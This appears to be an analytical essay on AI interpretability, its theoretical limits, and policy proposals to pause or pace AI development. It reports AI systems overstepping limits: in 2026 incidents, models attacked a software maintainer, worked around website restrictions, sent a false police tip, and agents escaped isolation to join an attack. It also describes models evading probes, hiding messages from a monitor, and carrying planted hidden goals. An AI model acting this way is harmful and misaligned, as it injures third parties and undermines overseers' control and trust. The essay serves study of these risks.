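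Goodfire attaches the probe to a frozen copy of the model so that the model in training can't improve its score by altering its own activations. The model in training writes an answer, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe turns the copy's activations into a reward. To earn a higher reward, the model has to change what it writes. Goodfire reports that this reduced invented facts and held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The probe could still detect invented facts when researchers applied it to the newly trained model.

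These are the company's own results, and the method doesn't rule out deception. A model could learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy doesn't detect. The copy also receives only the text, so it might miss a hidden plan that hasn't affected what the model has written so far.

Using interpretability in training could also spoil it as an independent check, which is how Amodei wants to use it. Goodfire suggests training with fast tools that need little compute, then testing the finished model with different, more thorough ones. It concedes that this solution is hypothetical and that the tools may share assumptions, such as superposition. A model that learned to evade the training tools might then evade the others as well.

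### Unexplained actions in 2026

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show that developers' control over AI is still incomplete. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that normally limit its use for cyberattacks. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), says no harm resulted.

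Ignorance probably doesn't explain the attacks. To test whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, investigators replayed the scenario and told it that its target was a real, unrelated person. It attacked just as often, although it may not have believed them. When they asked it about such an attack separately, it often described the attack as harmful.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. The experience with Sonnet 4.5 makes it hard to know how much of this improvement would carry over to real use. Such replays can show which changes to a prompt affect a model's conduct, but they can't identify the internal computation behind it. Anthropic's report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), calls the conduct "a severe form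 of dishonesty", which describes the behaviour without explaining it.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The investigators found that in most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Developers can use this pattern to write better tests, but not to identify which part of the model to change.

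Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but Philadelphia police called its two-month delay in detecting and reporting one case "unacceptable". In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*).

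Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like the insurer's payment limit, this works whatever causes the model's behaviour. But Anthropic can't use this measure to protect the public from the agents it sells, because many customers use them to act on the internet.

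## What people can follow, and whether AI may do the explaining

Anthropic could describe what its models did in these incidents, but not the computation that produced the behavior. Better tools might reveal that computation, but some critics argue that nobody could follow it however good the tools became. Several of their arguments use correct theorems that cover fewer cases than the critics suggest. People could also have another AI study the model and report back, but they would need a reason to trust the report.

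### Decisions with no short, exact explanation

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) claims that advanced AI will make some decisions for which no explanation is both fully accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He accepts that people can fully explain simple systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

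His example is a network that approves loans using 100 facts about each applicant. An applicant would learn very little from a list of all 100 facts and every weight. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

Whether the short explanation is wrong depends on how close the decision was. Suppose a loan requires 50 points, and an applicant's income and repayment record are worth 70. If the other 98 facts can subtract at most 15 points in total, those two facts guarantee approval, and an explanation that says so is short and exactly true. If the two were worth only 55, the explanation would have to include more facts. In a neural network the facts interact, so someone would have to prove the limit of 15. Network verifiers calculate limits of this kind.

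Yampolskiy also compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information. There are 2^*N* strings of *N* bits but only 2^*N* − 1 shorter strings, so no method can give every string its own shorter version. This is proved, but he only assumes that some AI decisions are like the strings that can't be shortened. Most strings have no useful patterns, but networks learn from data such as text and photographs, which have many. Yampolskiy also objects that an AI limited to decisions it can explain would not always make the best ones. That means requiring explanations may lead to some worse decisions, not that explanations are impossible. A bank might accept a few more bad loans if it could then give every applicant a true reason.

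Yampolskiy also argues from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some true statements unprovable. He matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the matching need not preserve meaning, which removes most of the argument's force. Anyone can prove that a network gives a certain output for a certain input with a finite calculation. Gödel's theorem might matter if the right decision depended on an unprovable statement, but few loan decisions do.

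Yampolskiy's claim that people aren't clever enough is the least proven. He predicts that nobody could grasp a concept that required an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score compares a person with other people, and nobody has shown that concepts have a minimum IQ. He also points out that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. He accepts that with unlimited time they could in theory follow what a machine does, so the barrier is practical.

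It can still be a high one. He gives the example of a chess computer that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three possible replies at each of 11 turns, the full proof covers about 177,000 lines of play. A good player could follow the main idea and leave the rest to an ordinary program. People would then only partly understand the decision, but they would have good reason to accept it.

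### What Rice's theorem leaves open

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as sending an email at some point. This holds for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

Suppose someone had a checker that could always determine whether a program ever sends an email. To find out whether a program P ever finishes, they could write a new program that runs P with its email blocked and then sends one email. The new program sends an email only if P finishes, so the checker could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

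An engineer can still prove something about one program, as with the warehouse robot. Developers can also use a checker that rejects whatever it can't prove safe. Linux does this with eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the core of the operating system. Its verifier accepts a program only if it can establish that the program will finish and will use only the memory it is allowed to. The verifier rejects some harmless programs, which developers then have to rewrite in a form it can check.

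A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each token, so the calculation always finishes. In principle a computer could check every input of a given length, but this would take far too long. An agent that works in an endless loop and keeps adding to its notes is more like the programs that Rice's theorem covers, though developers can limit its steps and memory. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* draws a similar distinction for cryptography, where impossibility results cover programs in general but not most of the programs that matter.

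A related argument, from *The limited upside of interpretability*, is that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it there. Even if this is true of exact predictions, people may be able to prove limits on what the agent will do. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off according to their neighbours, and nobody has a general shortcut for predicting the pattern. But since only neighbouring cells affect each other directly, no pattern can spread faster than one cell per step. The paper itself says that coarser models have a realistic chance of making reliable predictions.

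### Too many circuits to search

Even if an explanation exists, finding it may take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many natural tasks, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, are computationally intractable in the worst case. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which can form more than 10⁴³ different sets. That number doubles with each added head, and nobody knows a method that always avoids a search that grows this fast. Many of the tasks remain intractable even when an approximate answer would be enough.

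Some less ambitious tasks are easy. For example, a researcher can switch parts off one at a time until the behaviour changes, then switch the last one back on. The remaining circuit still works and contains at least one part it needs, though it may contain many it doesn't. Like Rice's theorem, the results about hard tasks concern the worst case, and real networks may be easier to analyse. But the results mean that researchers can't assume a quick method has found the smallest circuit.

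Researchers may also find several explanations that pass the same tests. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. For the "exactly one" function, one explanation might be that the network checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, and another might be that it checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is. Both give the right answer for all four possible inputs.

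Researchers often test an explanation of a network by matching its steps to patterns in the network's activations, then changing those patterns to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the matching can be. In one experiment, language models with random parameters passed such a test perfectly, although they could not do the task.

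Researchers can rule out many false matches by allowing only simple ones, such as single directions in the activations, but this relies on an assumption about how networks store information. They can also look for new inputs on which two explanations predict different results and check which prediction is right. If the network contains the mechanisms described by both explanations, a complete explanation has to include both.

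### Whether one answer requires knowing everything

Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) accepts that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible. One commenter asked what full understanding would mean. The commenter thought it unattainable if it means that a person could answer any question about a model without delegating to another system, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold.

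Gao could reply that a person only needs to look up the details relevant to one question. But the commenter argued that to answer even that question with certainty, the person has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. Suppose someone asks whether the model with the planted 2024 trigger writes secure code. A researcher might correctly describe the circuit that writes secure code in 2023 and still give the wrong answer, because another part of the model reacts to the year.

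A model's behaviour depends partly on things outside the model. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël gives the example of a system that follows recipes it looks up in a book. Someone could understand every part of the system and still not know what it will cook, because that depends on the book.

The commenter's argument is convincing if the goal is certainty about an ordinary large network, but the commenter assumes that a person has to rule out hidden structure. A program can do much of this work, as when a verifier checks every point in a range of inputs. Designers can also limit what hidden structure can affect, as with the insurer's payment limit.

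Another option is to settle for less than a full explanation of a model. *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* (2026) proposes that researchers aim to trace a fault to a particular mechanism, fix it, and certify that the fix preserves the desired behaviour on a limited set of inputs. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether people might explain a model separately for each small region of its data, without an overall explanation. This could be enough for a model with a narrow job, but a general chatbot would need very many regions, and someone would have to show that they cover everything users might type.

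Gao proposes to keep making the tests harder, for instance by replacing activations with ones predicted from an explanation, as Goodfire did for single neurons. He reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and a good score on one doesn't mean that an explanation is complete.

### Summaries that leave out the exceptions

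In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay on the website AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers are looking for a kind of explanation that is unlikely to exist. A frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, but people want an explanation they can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph. If a model could be explained that briefly, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. They also note that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next.

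A summary can describe a model's typical behaviour, but Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that it leaves out unusual cases, where the risks often are. They also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task, and those parts performed less well when the task's format changed slightly.

Engineers already work with systems too complex to describe in a paragraph. One person reading 250 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year would take about 6,000 years to read a terabyte of text. Six thousand people could read it in a year, and if it were well organised, each would rarely need the others' parts. If every part of a system divides into ten smaller parts, nine levels reach a billion components, so someone tracing a fault has to choose among ten parts only nine times. A description organised this way can also include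 rare cases. For example, the Linux kernel includes code for devices that hardly anyone owns, and a programmer can find it when one of them fails.

This reply depends on the system being what Simon called nearly decomposable, so that people can study one part without knowing the details of the rest. Engineers design software this way, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network will have this structure. Complexity is therefore a much stronger argument against explaining today's networks after training than against building AI from separate parts.

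Hendrycks and Hiscott go too far when they call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Chris Potts notes that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus built a better image classifier in 2013 by examining an existing one with their method, though this made AI more capable, not safer. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons and use them to steer models, without explaining every part. But the AxBench results show that a pattern that detects a concept well can be poor at controlling it.

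Optimists also make an assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, but that success depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Neither side has yet proved whether the important behaviour of large models is simple enough for people to follow.

### AI investigators

If a model has too many parts for people to study, AI can do much of the work. Barez and colleagues list six main directions in interpretability research, including automation and training models to interpret themselves. Much like a human researcher, an AI investigator forms a hypothesis about a model, chooses prompts or internal parts to examine, runs the experiment and revises the hypothesis.

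In July 2025 Anthropic researchers tested such an agent on a model in which colleagues had planted a hidden goal. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It identified the goal in 13 per cent of its investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

Repeating an investigation helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. If ten independent investigations each had a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75 per cent of the time. But the developer would have up to ten different reports and still need to know which to believe.

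*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, tests investigators on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Tools that produced good evidence when tested on their own often failed to help an AI investigator.

AI is better at describing single parts of a model, such as the neurons in Goodfire's tests. But describing a neuron is much easier than finding a hidden goal or a planted trigger, as GPT-6 Astra showed when it failed to find a trigger.

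### Models that report on themselves

A model might also explain itself. Its written reasoning can be misleading, so researchers have tested whether it can report on its activations. In a 2025 study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey had chosen the concept, so he could check the model's answer against it rather than judge whether the answer sounded plausible.

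Training can improve such reports. Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of explanations whose accuracy they could check with existing interpretability methods. The models learned to answer new questions about what their features represent and which words influenced an answer. A model generally explained itself better than another model could, even a more capable one, so it may have some access to its own workings that other models lack. But errors from the existing methods could also end up in the training data.

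In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried a simpler kind of self-report. They trained a model to follow each answer with a separate account of whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded this account only for honesty, so admitting a fault didn't reduce the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. Confessions are useful for monitoring, but they describe what the model did, not the computation that led to it, and they omit faults the model doesn't recognise.

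### Why trust the explainer?

If people don't trust a model and ask a second one to explain it, they need a reason to trust the second. A third model could explain the second, but then they would need a reason to trust the third. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* adds that an AI able to interpret very advanced systems would already be dangerous. It opposes making the survival of civilisation depend on such a speculative plan.

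An explainer can be wrong without intending to deceive. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns of this in tools that describe activations in sentences, such as natural language autoencoders. An explainer could also mislead people deliberately, and Yampolskiy expects advanced AI to be able to tailor believable lies to a particular person.

Simon Lermen and colleagues demonstrated a version of this in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (2025). They had language models write innocent-looking descriptions that hid what features represented. Other models could decode the hidden information and use it to predict the features' activations, so the descriptions scored about as well as honest ones. They also fooled the model assigned to oversee them. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a description tells people the truth if the predictions come from another AI that can decode hidden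 messages.

People can avoid this problem by making the predictions themselves, or by using a simple program that reads only the plain meaning of the explanation, and then comparing the predictions with what the model does. They don't have to trust the explainer, because a false explanation will eventually lead to a wrong prediction.

Random checks work well for common errors but not for rare ones. If an explanation makes a wrong prediction on one input in 1,000, about 3,000 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. If it is wrong on one input in a million, the same chance requires about three million checks. Someone could therefore hide a dangerous behaviour from random checks by keeping it rare. Investigators also need to search for inputs on which the explanation fails, and to change the parts of the AI mentioned in the explanation to see whether the behaviour changes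 as predicted.

Another approach is to have two AIs argue for opposing explanations and let a person judge, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Yampolskiy is surprised that anyone would make people the targets of competing AI arguments, since a persuasive AI could exploit the judge's weaknesses. The risk is smaller if the judge can settle disputed points by running an experiment on the model.

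For some claims, the chain of explainers can end in a system that people understand, such as a small proof checker, although a checked proof may not explain anything. People also have to choose what to ask. An honest explainer could answer every question about how a model writes code in 2023, but the model's developers might never think to ask how it writes code in 2024.

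## The time, money and agreements it would take

People need time to question an AI properly before they depend on it. A method that makes AI understandable in thirty years will be of little use if companies have handed most important work to opaque systems by then. The methods in Yudkowsky's imagined textbook from a hundred years in the future would have the same problem if people had to wait a century for them. A method that works today but makes AI a hundred times more expensive won't help much either, because a company that adopted it alone would lose its customers to companies that didn't.

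### How much time there may be

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 10 November 2026). At roughly that point, a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

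The forecasters' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its AI about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. The forecasters published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Outsiders will struggle to check it because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might hold progress back, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

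Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks and overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some support to both sides. In October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, but they are still far from replacing anyone.

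Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people can typically do. In December 2025 he gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expected AI that covers the whole range of human thought, including devising new scientific theories, three to six years later.

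Progress in understanding AI is slower. In 2025 Amodei bet that a reliable scan for faults in AI would arrive between 2030 and 2035. If capabilities keep improving at twice the old pace, the three years until 2030 will bring as much progress as six years used to, and the scan will have to work on the systems that exist by then. In September 2026 he wrote that Anthropic still understands only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Lindsey's team now favours research that could help within 18 months, but even that might not help until mid-2028. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI systems that people don't understand could be designing their own successors by that time.

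### People and money

Goodfire estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked full-time on interpretability research. Since then, companies have moved more staff to safety, which includes interpretability. At OpenAI, the time researchers recorded working on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, though the percentage alone does not show how many people that represents. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and is now moving more than 100 others, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

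Far more money is available for AI in general. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, the largest such sale on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is about a thousand times the £59 million budget of ARIA's programme on guaranteed safe AI, though Anthropic must pay for much more than research.

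More money for research would not solve the problem if the resulting method were too expensive to use. If an ordinary model cost $1 billion to train, a sparse network of similar ability would cost at least $100 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its share sale. No company would pay that much while its rivals trained ordinary models, so a law or treaty would have to require the method. Companies might adopt a method with modest drawbacks, like Steerling's, without being required to.

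### Halting first and understanding later

ControlAI, the nonprofit that Connor Leahy later joined, published a three-phase plan called *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Countries would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions strong enough to keep the ban from collapsing under rivalry between states or secret development. People would develop transformative AI only after that, using a mature science of intelligence that includes ways to measure it.

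The first phase has four conditions, listed by starship006 (2024), who objects that they are costly and would probably be unpopular. Nobody may build an AI that can break out of its environment or use AI to improve AI. Every system must be bounded, as in Conjecture's proposal, and none may be general enough to reach superhuman level across tasks. To enforce these conditions, states would have to license large models and give regulators the power to stop a training run or close a company. Cloud providers would have to know who their customers are and be able to shut them down.

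States would therefore have to enforce limits on AI before anyone had the science to measure it well. They would rely on substitutes, such as the amount of computation used in training, that become less reliable as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, it would fall by a factor of about a million in 20 years, and any limit meant to keep that ability out of reach would have to be lowered by the same factor.

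*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, restricts AI research as well as training and proposes a halt lasting decades. Its drafters hope that the restriction on research can be narrow. A narrow restriction would be hard to define, though, because research that explains neural networks can also help people make them more capable. Banning such research would slow the science that is supposed to allow the halt to end.

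MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes letting countries permit more uses of AI as understanding improves, starting with narrow systems for fields such as medicine. Meanwhile, an international project might develop advanced AI slowly and under guard.

*A Narrow Path* also calls for regulators that are adequately independent of politics, which is unrealistic in China's one-party system. Inspection may work better there. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the government.

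### What evidence could lift a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. MIRI similarly wants a halt to last until there is justified confidence that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe.

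Neither condition specifies what scientists would need to see. A "safety case", which engineers use for things like nuclear plants, makes this more concrete by dividing a conclusion into claims that each need evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in this way. The argument's claims include that current techniques can reach superintelligence and that a misaligned superintelligence would overpower human oversight. According to the paper, the book argues much less fully for its claims that a treaty is the best remedy and that countries need one now. Someone who wanted to lift a ban could set out the opposite argument in the same way, and critics could point to the claim they rejected.

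Part of the evidence might come from blind audits, in which one team plants faults in models and another looks for them. If auditors found the fault in each of 59 models, people could be 95 per cent confident that the method catches at least 95 per cent of such faults. Current methods fall far short of this. Even with natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's auditors usually failed to find the model's hidden motivation.

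Even a perfect score would apply only to faults like the planted ones, in models like those tested. The Statement concerns systems that don't exist yet, and nobody could safely build one to collect the missing evidence. Scientists would need a reason to think results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. A theory of training could supply one if it had correctly predicted how several new generations of models would behave before anyone trained them. Proofs about containment could help too, since a proof that software blocks every route to the internet holds however clever the AI is, provided the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

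"Broad consensus" is also vague about who has to agree. If lifting the ban required agreement from both Belrose and Yudkowsky, it might last forever. A vote among company scientists could end it too early, because many of the people who know most about frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. States would do better to settle on the tests before anyone knows which systems would pass.

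### Anthropic's six weeks

Dario Amodei wants to slow AI down without stopping it. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. The essay followed a July incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026).

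On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if safety had not improved enough by then. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety, alignment and security work during that time.

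He wants a law to go further. Companies would have to assess risks before training or using a new frontier model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Regulators could block a model whose safety had not kept up with its abilities. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a model significantly more capable than earlier ones to help build its successors.

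Suppose a company takes six months to build each model and relies on its newest one throughout. That wait of two to three months would lengthen the cycle to eight or nine months. If AI's help cut the work to one month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to three or four months, so the rule would slow companies most when AI was improving itself fastest. Anthropic's 14 days would add only about 8 per cent to a six-month cycle. The real delays would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

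Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work. The company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Embedded evaluators could check such things, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full access they promised. He also doubts that a law requiring risk reports could stop a reluctant company from gaming them.

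### The case against waiting

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He objects that it would delay whatever good AI can do, and he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. These are separate objections, and thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every country. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

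Rivals may well refuse to wait. After the September essay, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

Cheating would also be hard to detect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests left out underground ones, which other countries could not reliably detect. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

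The same article describes a mathematical model of a race in which the leader may pause while the country behind sprints to overtake it. In that model, the sprint ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its chip supply is cut. In a simplified version, winning is worth 100 and stopping is worth 0. If a country thinks racing carries a 20 per cent chance of losing control, racing is worth 80 minus a fifth of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will race unless that harm exceeds 400. At a 50 per cent chance, harm above 100 is enough to stop it. Convincing evidence of danger, which interpretability might provide, could therefore make an agreement possible where threats would not.

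Waiting could also slow progress in understanding AI, since researchers can learn more from stronger models. Amodei says that in 2023 models were too weak for serious study of deception or loss of control. That is a good argument against having stopped in 2023, but a weaker one against stopping now, because researchers could keep studying today's models during a pause in training. Amodei calls these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Researchers would still not learn about problems that appear only in more capable models.

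AI can also speed up the research, as agents already do by labeling neurons and writing proofs. But companies can use the same agents to improve capabilities, and the agents seem better suited to that because it is easier to check whether a benchmark score rose than whether an explanation is true. The exemption in Anthropic's 14-day rule addresses this on a small scale, since for two weeks people may use the newest model to study AI but not to make it more capable. The value of that head start depends on how far people can trust the model's explanations, which is hard to establish in two weeks.
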